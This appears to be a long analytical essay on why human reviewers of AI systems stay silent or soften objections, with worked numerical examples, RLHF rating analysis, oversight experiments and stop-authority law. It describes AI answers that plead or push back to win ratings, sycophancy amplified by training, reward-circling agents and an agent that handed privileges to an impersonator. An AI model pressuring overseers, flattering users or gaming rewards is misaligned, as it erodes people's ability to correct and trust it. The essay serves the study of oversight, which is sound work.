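The state and the overseer differ most in what they are trying to achieve. In Treisman's model, a state can do well by demanding less from its most aggressive provinces, a policy he calls *anticipatory appeasement*. An overseer who did the same would check the pushiest agent least and wouldn't know what she had missed, whereas a state that accepts less tax knows how much money it has lost.

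### Open and silent concessions

The reviewer's company might let agents rename files without approval but forbid them to delete a database unless a person has tested the backup. This is a concession, and the company might even have made it because reviewers were tired of arguing. But someone with the authority to make the decision made it, and everyone can see its limits. If renamed files start to break things, the company can find the cause and withdraw the permission.

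If the reviewer lets the deletion through to avoid another argument, the record shows only that she approved it, and her manager will probably assume she judged the plan safe. Nobody else knows she made a concession, so nobody can reconsider it. Her colleagues may still be refusing identical plans, which gives anyone who wants a plan approved, human or AI, a reason to look for the most lenient reviewer. A shared rule removes that reason, much as a state in Treisman's account reveals nothing about its strength by giving way when all the others would too.

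Anthropic's decision to let Claude end some conversations was an open concession of this kind. The company published the conditions, called the feature an experiment and asked users to report surprising uses. Openness has a drawback, because a system with access to the limits can work out how far it can push without meeting resistance. An authorised concession can also be unwise, as when an employer openly weakens oversight to meet a deadline, but the overseer then at least has a written decision to object to.

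## How much unspoken or softened objection harms oversight

When overseers hold back objections, for whatever reason, the harm depends on how many real faults get through as a result. Nobody seems to have counted these faults in the oversight of advanced AI systems. Simple arithmetic can still show when silence matters most, and some evidence comes from managers who checked documents and people who trained robots.

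### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They illustrate how silence affects oversight and don't estimate how common it is.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are faulty. A reviewer checks them all and can stop any decision by objecting to it. She privately notices 40 of the 50 faults, a detection rate of 80%, and wrongly doubts 19 of the 950 sound decisions.

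If she voices every doubt, she stops 59 decisions and approves 94.1%. Ten faults still pass because she missed them. If she voices only 60% of her doubts, she stops 24 of the 40 faults she noticed. The other 16 pass along with the ten she missed, for a total of 26. She also voices fewer mistaken doubts, so her approval rate rises to about 96.5%.

A manager who watches only the approval rate would think that the system had improved, and might give it more freedom. Reviewing her objections wouldn't correct him, because about 68% of them are right whether she voices every doubt or only 60% of them. He would have to look for faults among the decisions she approved, where the fault rate is about 1.1% in the first case and 2.7% in the second. A small audit could still mislead him. If she voiced only 60% of her doubts and he checked 100 of her approvals, he would find one fault or none about a quarter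 of the time, a result he would also expect if she voiced them all.

The share of faults an overseer stops is the share she notices multiplied by the share of her doubts she voices. If she notices 80% of faults and voices 60% of her doubts, she stops 48%. Improving only one of these rates therefore has limited value. If she noticed all of 50 faults but still voiced only 60% of her doubts, 20 faults would pass, compared with 10 if she noticed 80% and voiced every doubt.

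Silence matters less when overseers notice little. If a reviewer detects only 30% of the 50 faults, 35 pass when she voices every doubt and 41 when she voices 60% of them. Silence therefore adds six faults, compared with 16 at a detection rate of 80%. If people mostly fail through automation bias, as the sceptics think, encouraging them to speak up would prevent few faults. The nurses in the 1966 hospital experiment had a voicing rate of about 8%. A reviewer with that voicing rate who noticed 80% of faults would let 47 of the 50 through and approve 99.5% of decisions.

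Softened objections do less damage than silence if people sometimes act on them. Suppose the reviewer reports all 40 faults but describes 16 as minor suggestions, and the project lead acts on half of those. Eight softened objections then fail, and 18 faults pass in total. Her voicing rate would still be 100%, so a company that measured only whether she reported faults would miss the problem.

The example also treats all faults as equally serious. Suppose four of the 40 faults she notices would each cost the company $1 million, and the other 36 would cost $10,000 each. If she keeps quiet about 16 of them at random, the expected loss is about $1.7 million. If she keeps quiet about the four worst and 12 others, it is about $4.1 million, even though she voices the same share of faults. The second case could easily happen, because an objection to a serious fault is more likely to delay a launch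 or embarrass a manager.

### Adding a second reviewer

A company might respond by having a second person check the same decisions. Suppose that both reviewers notice 80% of faults and voice 60% of their doubts, and that either of them can stop a decision. The benefit depends on how similar they are:

| How the two reviewers behave | Faults that pass, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| They notice faults and speak up independently | About 14 |
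| They notice the same faults but decide separately whether to speak | About 16 |
| They notice faults separately but keep quiet about the same ones | About 21 |
| They notice the same faults and keep quiet about the same ones | 26 |

Each reviewer alone lets 52% of faults through. If the two act independently, 27% of faults (52% × 52%), or about 14, get past both. If they notice and withhold exactly the same things, the second reviewer stops no additional faults.

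In this example, reviewers do more damage by keeping quiet about the same faults than by overlooking the same ones. This is also a realistic danger, because two reviewers with different expertise may notice different faults but both avoid subjects that annoy the manager they share. The interviews with MBA students suggested that colleagues often keep quiet about the same things.

Two independent reviewers who each voice 60% of their doubts let 14 faults through, compared with ten for one reviewer who voices all of hers, even though the company pays for twice as much checking.

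### Softened ratings in training

When raters soften their judgement, the effect can reach later versions of a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers, and a separate program called a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the formula that developers widely use to turn choices into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the chance that a rater prefers A is

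P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

The probability that one answer beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If answer A scores one point lower than answer B, A wins 27% of the time.

Equal courtesy to both answers cancels out, because it leaves the difference unchanged. Courtesy does have an effect if raters extend it only to answers that put pressure on them. Suppose a user has told the model that its code contains a bug. One answer corrects the bug. The other insists that the code is fine and asks the user to trust the hard work that went into it. Without any favouritism, a rater would judge the second answer one point worse. But she may feel sorry for the model, or find it awkward to reject something so insistent, and give the answer a bonus:

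| Bonus for the answer that pleads or pushes back | Remaining difference in score | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 27% |
| Half a point | −0.5 | 38% |
| One point | 0 | 50% |

With a half-point bonus, training still discourages the worse answer, but less strongly than it should. With a full point, the two answers score the same and training no longer discourages pressure. With more than a point, training rewards the worse answer. When the two answers are equally good, any bonus makes training reward pressure, and a half-point bonus would make the insistent answer win 62% of the time.

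Training can then turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model pleads or pushes back in 10% of its answers, and raters give those answers a half-point bonus even though they are only as good as the rest. Training with β = 2 raises their share to 23%. Stronger training, with β = 4, raises it to 45%, even though the raters' preference is the same.

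Shapira and colleagues studied a different behaviour, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. They proved that training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers tend to score higher than corrections, and traced the higher scores to bias in raters' choices. In their computer experiments, these score gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up. They also worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase. A developer could similarly subtract points for pleading, but would need a reliable way to distinguish pleading from a model's justified defence of a correct answer.

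The mathematics doesn't show that raters give such a bonus. Pleading swayed some people who met the robot Nao, but it put off people using companion apps, and a rater who feels manipulated might deduct points.

Collecting more ratings may not solve the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers what happens if stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. Changes that vary randomly from rater to rater average out as the data grow, but a shift in the same direction among most raters remains in the average however many raters there are. Developers may also miss this shift when they check whether raters agree, since raters who share a bias agree with each other. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and it concerns stress rather than courtesy, but the same statistical argument applies to any shared bias.

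### Praise for learning robots

People who train machines directly tend to reward them more than they punish them. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot a task by rewarding and punishing it. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, report that 16 of the 18 gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was generally performing worst. Knox and Stone also examined records of 46 people who had taught software to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and found that all but one gave more praise than criticism overall.

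This generosity accumulates when a machine adds up its praise over time. Suppose a robot receives half a point for every step. It collects five points if it walks straight to its goal in ten steps, which ends the task, but 50 if it walks in circles for 100 steps. A robot that tries to maximise its total will therefore avoid the goal. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

Knox and Stone tested this with feedback from 19 people who had taught the driving task. They varied the discount factor, which sets how much the software values future praise compared with immediate praise. At 0, only immediate praise counts, while at 1, praise in the distant future counts just as much. With a discount factor of 1, the feedback of all 19 people led to the worst possible performance. When they watched the software use five people's feedback, it went round in circuits each time. It performed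 better when it gave little weight to future praise.

Raters' politeness doesn't bias a comparison between two answers to the same request, because it raises both scores equally. It could bias the results if a developer had people rate each step of an AI agent's work and added up the scores, since politeness would add more to the total of an agent that took more steps.

The teachers may have been praising progress, though, rather than softening their criticism. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave it a score from −50 (representing a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). Depending on the group, the dog took a bad, acceptable or good route on its first two attempts. On the third, every dog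 took the acceptable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

All participants therefore saw the same first step on the third attempt. Those whose dog had been bad gave that step an average of 9.8 points, while the average was −18.3 among those whose dog had already been acceptable and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good. The participants evidently judged the step against what the dog had done before.

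Judging by progress explains early praise at least as well as courtesy does, because a beginner has plenty of room to improve. The negative scores also show that people will criticise a virtual animal when it disappoints them. But judging by progress can weaken oversight even when reviewers don't soften their feedback. If a reviewer writes "much better" because an agent now deletes the wrong file once a week instead of once a day, her manager may think the agent is ready to work alone.

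### Checking the work of an AI "employee"

An experiment by Boston University and the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) came closer to the work of an overseer. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and analysed the results of 813 who went on to complete the experiment properly. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The documents were the same for everybody, but the managers received different accounts of who had written them:

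- An AI tool that the manager had used.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager.
- Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager.

According to BCG's summary of an article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was called an employee. But in the original paper, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results across all the managers surveyed. It mattered only for the 23% whose own companies already listed AI agents on an organisational chart.

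Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors managers caught with the share of their flags that were right. Managers in this subgroup averaged 0.44 when they thought a tool had written the documents. The AI employee label lowered the score by about 0.07, or 16%. The paper's other figures imply that the share of errors they caught fell by about 18%, so BCG's summary seems to report the subgroup's result as if it applied to all managers.

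The subgroup result is also fairly uncertain. If the 23% held among those who completed the experiment, only about 60 managers in the subgroup received each label. The label's effect in the subgroup differed from its effect among other managers by 0.084, with a standard error of 0.039, which is only narrowly significant by the usual test. The public part of the experiment's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention this subgroup, but the registration also includes an analysis plan that isn't public. Companies that list AI agents on their charts tend to be larger and keener on AI, but Wiles and colleagues didn't find the same pattern when they divided managers by company size, industry or use of AI.

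Politeness is a poor explanation for the result. Managers who went easy on ALEX-3 out of politeness should have gone at least as easy on Alex, a human colleague whose feelings could be hurt, but the human label caused no comparable fall in accuracy.

Shifted responsibility fits the evidence better. Managers in the subgroup who had reviewed ALEX-3's work assigned themselves about nine percentage points less responsibility for the documents than those who had reviewed the tool's work, and assigned the AI about eight points more. In an interview Krass describes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a manager whose company had named its agent Kevin said that people responded to errors by asking why Kevin had made a mistake.

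The managers in the subgroup were also more likely to ask for someone else to review the documents. The AI employee label raised the share who asked from about 50% to 72%, even though the researchers had set up the task so that anyone who had already caught most of the errors would lose out by asking. If the managers had simply trusted the AI more, they should have asked less often. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles, who led the study, told HCAMag that the managers didn't necessarily think the work was good but felt that checking it was "already not my job".

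But feeling less responsible doesn't always make people careless. Among managers whose companies had no AI agents on their charts, those who thought a human had written the documents took about six points less responsibility than those who thought a tool had, but their accuracy was almost the same. They may have been used to checking the work of people who reported to them, but not the work of an AI employee.

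The experiment doesn't show whether the managers overlooked more errors or noticed them and didn't flag them, because nobody asked them privately what they had seen. They probably noticed fewer, since they had little reason to stay silent when no real colleague would read their comments. In a real company, their requests for a second review might have made up for some of the missed errors, depending on whether the second reviewer checked carefully or assumed that the manager already had.

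### Why rewarding agreement makes reports less useful

The economist Canice Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how a company can teach honest employees to distort what they report. In his model, a firm wants a worker to investigate a question but can't see how hard she works or check her answer against the truth. It can only compare her report with what her supervisor has found out for himself. The distortion then arises in four steps:

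1. The firm pays the worker more when her report is close to the supervisor's opinion, because a careful investigation should usually lead them to similar answers.
2. The worker has some idea of what the supervisor thinks.
3. She earns more by moving her report towards that opinion, even when her own evidence points elsewhere.
4. The supervisor can't fully correct for this, because he doesn't know exactly what she thought his opinion was. Her report therefore tells him less about what she found.

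For example, a reviewer might estimate a 10% chance that an AI agent's plan will fail, and guess that her manager would put it at 2%. If her bonus depends on agreeing with him, she might report 4%. He would take her report as support for his view, although her evidence contradicted it.

In Prendergast's model, the firm has to choose between effort and honesty. A large reward for agreement makes the worker investigate harder but also conform more. The firm may therefore do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. Conformity also encourages firms to leave more decisions to those at the top. In AI oversight, this would give more decisions to managers, who usually have the least direct contact with the system's faults.

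In the worked example, 5% of the AI system's decisions are faulty before review. That share falls to 1.1% among decisions approved by the candid reviewer, but only to 2.7% among those approved by the reviewer who voices 60% of her doubts. The two reviewers' approvals look the same, but the manager should have less confidence in the second reviewer's.

Ewerhart and Schmitz later showed, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, that this distortion isn't inevitable, because a well-designed contract can make a worker both investigate and report truthfully. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, studied an adviser who needs an incentive to do research. On low-cost projects, the incentive leads her to understate the size of what she finds but not its direction, which is very close to softening. The person she advises does best to ignore mild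 recommendations on such projects. An overseer who softens a real warning could therefore be ignored because her manager has learned to disregard mild warnings.

These mathematical models assume that people respond only to incentives, and none of them measures how much real overseers distort their reports. But they do show that a company could silence reviewers by accident, without threatening anyone, if it scored them on how often they agreed with a senior colleague. Developers could also discourage raters from objecting by paying them according to how often they agree with each other. A rater who thinks an answer is bad but expects the others to like it would then earn more by favoring it.

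### When silence does little harm

Many withheld objections cause no damage, but accident reviews don't cover those cases. Silence should matter much less in three situations.

*Another check catches the fault.* Suppose an automated test catches 90% of the faults that get past the reviewer. If she voices every doubt, one fault reaches customers, and if she voices 60% of her doubts, between two and three do. Her silence then lets through fewer than two extra faults, compared with 16 without the test. But the test helps only if it detects the kinds of fault she keeps quiet about. In the database example, a test that compares the original records with the copy would not reveal that the website can't use the copy.

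Withholding or softening an objection does less harm when someone can later undo the agent's mistake. If an agent gives a file a confusing name, a colleague can rename it the next day, but a late objection is useless if the agent has deleted the only copy of a customer database. Even a reversible mistake has to be noticed in time, and the silent overseer may be the only person who has noticed it. An error in how an agent calculates customers' bills is easy to correct after a day, but after a year the company might have to repay thousands of people, some of whom it can no longer find.

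*The doubt was mistaken.* When the reviewer voices 60% of her doubts, she spares the company about eight unnecessary delays but lets 16 more faults through. The company therefore benefits only if an unnecessary delay does more than twice as much harm as a fault. This balance can change when the system is more reliable. In the earlier example, where only one plan in a hundred was faulty, about six of every seven doubts were mistaken. Staying silent about a choice of variable name would then usually save time, but staying silent about a plan to delete customer records would still be unwise, because one real fault could do far more harm than six unnecessary checks.

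An overseer can't know beforehand that her doubt is mistaken, and she may also be wrong that another check will catch a fault or that someone can reverse it. If she is relying on either when she approves a plan, she could say so. Her manager could then correct her if the check doesn't exist or the backup has never worked.

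## What gets objections made, and what that shows about the cause

A company can learn why its overseers hold back by changing their working conditions and seeing when they object more. Hiding reviewers' names from their manager or from the AI agent, as suggested earlier, would help show which one they fear. If oversight is weak for one of the other reasons, different changes should help. Most trials with human teams have tested training, so the table also includes the possibility that people don't know how to word an objection.

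| Suspected cause | Change that should help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy towards the AI | Reviewers rate the AI outside its own conversation | Mostly negative. When Heyselaar repeated the 1999 politeness experiment, average ratings were the same on either computer. The computers were not chatbots. |
| Fear of the AI | The AI can't see who objected | No direct test in any study described so far. People obeyed AI supervisors less readily than human ones, which counts weakly against this cause. |
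| Fear of the employer | Protected reporting, and overrides without written justification | Indirect support. People with little power withheld less when their supervisor seemed open. No study described so far removed the need to justify overrides. |
| Too much trust in the AI | Reviewers judge the case before they see the AI's answer | The most direct support. Research that Choudhuri and colleagues summarise found that thinking first reduces overreliance. |
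| Not knowing how to object | Training in what to say | Mixed results from hospitals. |

A change can help for a reason other than the one it was meant to test. For example, moving ratings to a separate form might improve them because raters have more time to think, even if politeness never affected their ratings.

Testing one change at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose 100 reviewers are keeping quiet about a fault. Of these, 40 fear only their manager, 10 fear only the agent, and 50 fear both. Hiding their names from the agent would free only 10 to speak, although 60 fear it. Hiding their names from the manager would free 40, and hiding them from both would free all 100. The company should therefore try the changes together as well as separately.

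### Training crews to challenge the captain

Airlines began teaching junior pilots to challenge captains after accidents such as the crash of United Airlines Flight 173 in December 1978. The captain kept the aircraft circling near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer warned him that fuel was running low, but neither the engineer nor the first officer insisted on landing. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended assertiveness training for junior crew, and in 1981 United started a programme of the kind now called *crew resource management*, in which junior crew practise challenging captains and captains learn to invite challenges.

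In 2001 the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of this training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and worked together better afterwards, but the reviewers couldn't establish whether it had made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that a modest improvement is hard to detect, and once airlines train nearly everyone, there are few untrained crews for comparison.

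How people are trained seems to matter. In 1996 Kimberly Smith-Jentsch, Salas and David Baker compared ways of teaching team members to be assertive. Lectures and demonstrations improved attitudes, but changing behaviour required practice with feedback.

Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and try again if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article about halting AI systems, reports that pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. This figure doesn't measure how often pilots voice objections they have, because some crews may not notice the problem and others may believe they can correct it in time. But it shows that training, a clear rule and the means to follow it don't guarantee that people will act. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

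### Raising a concern twice, then acting

Medicine borrowed the *two-challenge rule* from aviation. A team member who sees a problem states her concern, and states it again if the answer doesn't resolve it. If the second answer doesn't resolve it either, she stops the procedure, takes over or calls someone more senior.

In the database example, the reviewer would first say that nobody has tested the copy. If she still had doubts after the agent vouched for its copying tool, she would explain them and block the plan unless the agent's next answer resolved them. The rule makes deference harder because it doesn't let her end the exchange with "you know this system better than I do", but it doesn't help a reviewer who never makes the first challenge.

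May Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the rule to trainee anaesthesiologists and gave them chances to challenge colleagues during simulated operations. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) report in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* that the trainees spoke up more after the training, but less than the researchers had hoped, even though they knew they would have chances to practise. The trainees were also less likely to challenge the circulating nurse, who supports the team from outside the sterile area. If fear of rank had been their main problem, they should have found the nurse easier to challenge than a surgeon.

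A randomised trial found no benefit from training experienced doctors to speak up. In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2015) studied 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. The 35 in the training group attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and the 36 in the control group attended it afterwards. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each created a problem that called for a challenge. The researchers reviewed the videos and found no significant difference between the groups for any of the three problems.

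The trial could have missed a useful effect. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only 25% of the participants challenged the fellow anaesthesiologist. If training raised a rate like that to 40%, a trial with groups of this size would miss the change about three times in four. But the trial's design was stronger than that of Pian-Smith's study, which compared the same trainees before and after the training. Some of their improvement may have come from repeating the exercise.

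When Raemer and colleagues discussed the simulation with participants, the most common obstacles were uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and the repercussions they expected. Fear was therefore one obstacle among several, as in the studies of employee silence. Participants named a second opinion among the things that helped. It can settle whether there is a problem, which a script for objecting can't do. Their answer fits the idea that the nurses in the second telephone-order experiment refused partly because they could consult colleagues.

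### When attitudes change but behaviour doesn't

Asking people whether they feel able to speak up is much easier than observing whether they do. The 2014 review *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* found two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training, and three that showed only that more staff felt able to speak up.

Attitudes and behaviour can change independently, so a company that relied on a staff survey would have misjudged both of these training programmes. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study by O'Connor and colleagues in which new doctors watched senior physicians talk about times when they had struggled to be assertive as interns. Some of the new doctors' attitudes towards speaking up to seniors seem to have improved, but their behaviour in practical exercises did not change significantly. *Systematic review of the characteristics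 of brief team interventions to clarify roles* describes the opposite result in a 2010 study by Weaver and colleagues, in which operating-room teams had four hours of teamwork training with role play. The teams communicated better, held better briefings before operations and supported each other more, but their answers to questionnaires about attitudes and safety culture stayed the same.

Sayre and colleagues tested something close to the employer explanation by showing nurses videos of senior staff saying that they expected nurses to speak up and would support them. The nurses then discussed what stopped them from speaking up and wrote action plans. Their scores for speaking up improved, while those of a control group did not. This suggests that permission from senior staff helps, but the discussion and plans may also have contributed, and the scores came from a survey and the nurses' lists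 of their own behaviour.

Giving people a set moment to object may also help. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* studied surgical teams that added a short briefing during operations. Scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating nurses said they were less hesitant to speak up than before. The average ratings were already high, around 6 out of 7, and measured how people felt. An AI agent could similarly pause before any step it can't reverse and ask the reviewer what still worries her.

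Few studies measured whether patients were safer, and those that counted reports are hard to interpret. Johnson and Kimsey found a marked fall in near misses and serious events that required investigation after a course on questioning authority. Shapiro and colleagues trained clinicians to challenge unprofessional behaviour, and the number of reported concerns rose over three years. Both teams presented the change as an improvement, but a fall in near-miss reports can mean that staff now catch mistakes earlier or that they have stopped reporting them, and a rise in reported concerns can mean that conduct has got worse or that people have become more willing to report it.

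### An audit with planted faults

To interpret a count of reports, an employer needs to know how many problems there were and how many were noticed. Researchers can control the number of problems by creating them. In *U Can't Touch This*, Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022) had a doctor secretly working with them break minor hygiene rules in front of anaesthesia teams. One group then received information about hygiene, while another received the same information plus training in speaking up. Comparing the groups helps separate knowing a rule from being willing to say that a doctor has broken it.

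A company could go further with its AI reviewers by also recording their private doubts. The experiment that presented an AI system as an employee planted errors but had no such record. An audit could work like this:

1. An auditor from outside the team hides 100 plans with known faults among several thousand ordinary ones, and makes sure that the faulty plans can't run even if a reviewer approves them.
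2. Before deciding on a plan, each reviewer records any doubt in a separate channel that only the auditor can read.
3. The reviewer then approves the plan, refuses it or comments on it as usual.
4. The auditor compares the private notes with the objections.

If the reviewers note 80 of the 100 faults and raise 48 of those 80, their detection rate is 80% and their voicing rate is 60%. Without the private notes, the company would know only that they had raised 48 faults. It would get the same figure from a team that noticed only 48 faults and raised them all.

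The auditor also has to count how often reviewers doubt sound plans, because a reviewer who doubted every plan would have a perfect detection rate. For softened comments, the auditor could use the earlier test of whether someone who read only the comment would know that the plan must not run.

A voicing rate of 60% based on 80 noted faults has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 70%, and the interval would be wider if a few reviewers had noted most of the faults. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% after hiding reviewers' names from their manager, the company would need about 150 noted faults before the change and another 150 after it. If reviewers notice 80% of planted faults, the company would have to plant nearly 190 each time.

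Two mistakes would make the results seriously misleading, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | Faults noted | Faults raised | Apparent detection rate | Apparent voicing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audit works | 80 | 48 | 80% | 60% |
| Reviewers think their manager reads the notes | 50 | 48 | 50% | 96% |
| Reviewers recognise the planted faults | 95 | 94 | 95% | 99% |

Reviewers who think their manager reads their notes leave out the doubts they don't intend to raise. They then seem to have missed the faults, so the company may pay for training in spotting faults when the problem is that reviewers are afraid to report them. An outside auditor could reduce this risk by giving the company only totals and deleting the notes. In a team of three, though, even totals may reveal who kept quiet.

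Reviewers who recognise a planted fault know that someone is scoring them and that refusing the plan won't delay a real project. This makes them more willing to object, so the audit is a poor measure of how they treat real faults. To make planted faults harder to recognise, the auditor can copy them from past incidents and spread them over several months. Afterwards, the auditor can ask reviewers to guess which plans were fake. If they guess no better than chance, they couldn't tell the fake plans from the real ones.

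The private question can also change what it measures. A reviewer who has to record her doubts may look harder for faults, and once she has written one down she may feel obliged to raise it. The company can check for this by asking only half the reviewers. If both halves object equally often, the question probably isn't affecting them much.

### Who may stop a system without asking

An overseer who needs permission to stop a system may have to persuade the people she is afraid of. Other industries have let some people stop a machine or train first and explain later. For example, anyone can press the stop button on an escalator. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required guards, gatekeepers and others who might be near an obstruction to carry small explosive charges to place on the track. A driver who heard one go off had to stop, whoever had placed it.

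Stopping can be dangerous, so some industries divide the authority to do it. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a hazard, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit gives the order, since an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent. A company with AI agents could use a similar division for a system that controls machinery. For the database move, where a pause does little harm, it could let any reviewer halt the plan at once and require a manager to give written reasons for restarting it. Like Green's proposal, this would make whoever wants to continue justify doing so.

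Rules on AI seldom settle who has the authority to stop an AI system. Perez examined 40 laws, technical standards and company policies and found that only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping. The EU AI Act's rule on stop buttons, for example, does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence.

Perez also had two language models from different companies classify 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents where AI was central to the harm, nobody stopped the system. This figure doesn't measure how often overseers kept quiet, because often nobody had the authority or the technical means to stop the system, and because a database of reported harms tends to leave out systems that someone stopped in time.

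Having the authority to stop something may not be enough to make people do it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts station, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, and so may the publicity about the death, but two incidents are too few to tell which mattered.

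*The Law of Stop* proposes several legal changes that would make an overseer's objection more effective:

- Every company that controls part of an AI agent's operation, such as the model or the servers, would have to maintain the ability to stop that part. In an emergency, a public agency could order it to do so.
- If a company using an AI system had credible evidence that it should be stopped, the authorities would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.
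- Independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to inspect models and test results, and to have the authorities answer their findings.
- Physical equipment controlled by an AI agent would have a manual stop that anyone present could use.
- Some actions would take effect only after a delay. A deleted database would remain recoverable for a time, for example.

The delay would help the reviewer most directly, because she could change her mind after approving the plan. Requiring a decision might also encourage people who stay silent because they expect no response. None of this would make an overseer notice a fault, and a right to stop a system is of little use to someone who expects her manager to resent her for using it.

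Giving everybody the right also has drawbacks. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of emergency alarms in a single year. Software adds the problem of impersonation. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. A remote AI agent therefore needs a reliable way to check who is giving the order, unlike an escalator, which can stop for anyone who presses the button.

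### Legal protection under California's SB 53

An overseer at an AI company may find that her managers won't act and that she has to report them. SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, gives some employees in this position legal protection. It protects "covered employees" at developers of the most powerful models, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

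A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports. If she sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

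Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports and responses every quarter with senior officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Anonymity addresses fear of reprisal, and the updates address the belief that speaking up is useless, but nobody can yet tell from public data whether the law has reduced either cause of silence.

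SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also fall into one of a few categories, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that employees may hesitate to report a new kind of risk because they can't calculate whether it would reach that threshold. It also says the law leaves unclear which employees are covered. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, but many safety concerns don't involve a violation.

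The law does not protect some of the people most likely to find faults. AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, but amendments in the California Legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The law does not cover outside evaluators either.

An employee with only an early suspicion may use the anonymous channel if she sincerely believes there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If the company discovers who she is and her grounds were weak, she may have no claim. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit could cost the company more, but the employee would have to bring it herself.

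According to Perez, Connecticut adopted similar protections that took effect in October 2026, the EU applies its general whistleblower rules to violations of the AI Act, and New York's law on advanced AI has no whistleblower provision of its own.

These laws cover a last resort, while most objections are routine, such as giving a low rating or refusing a plan. SB 53 would not help the reviewer in the database example, because the reviewer's company doesn't build advanced models and the objection is about the company's own records. A ban on retaliation also can't easily stop colleagues from treating someone as a troublemaker.

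From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. A rise in reports could mean that AI companies have become more dangerous or that their employees have become more willing to speak up.
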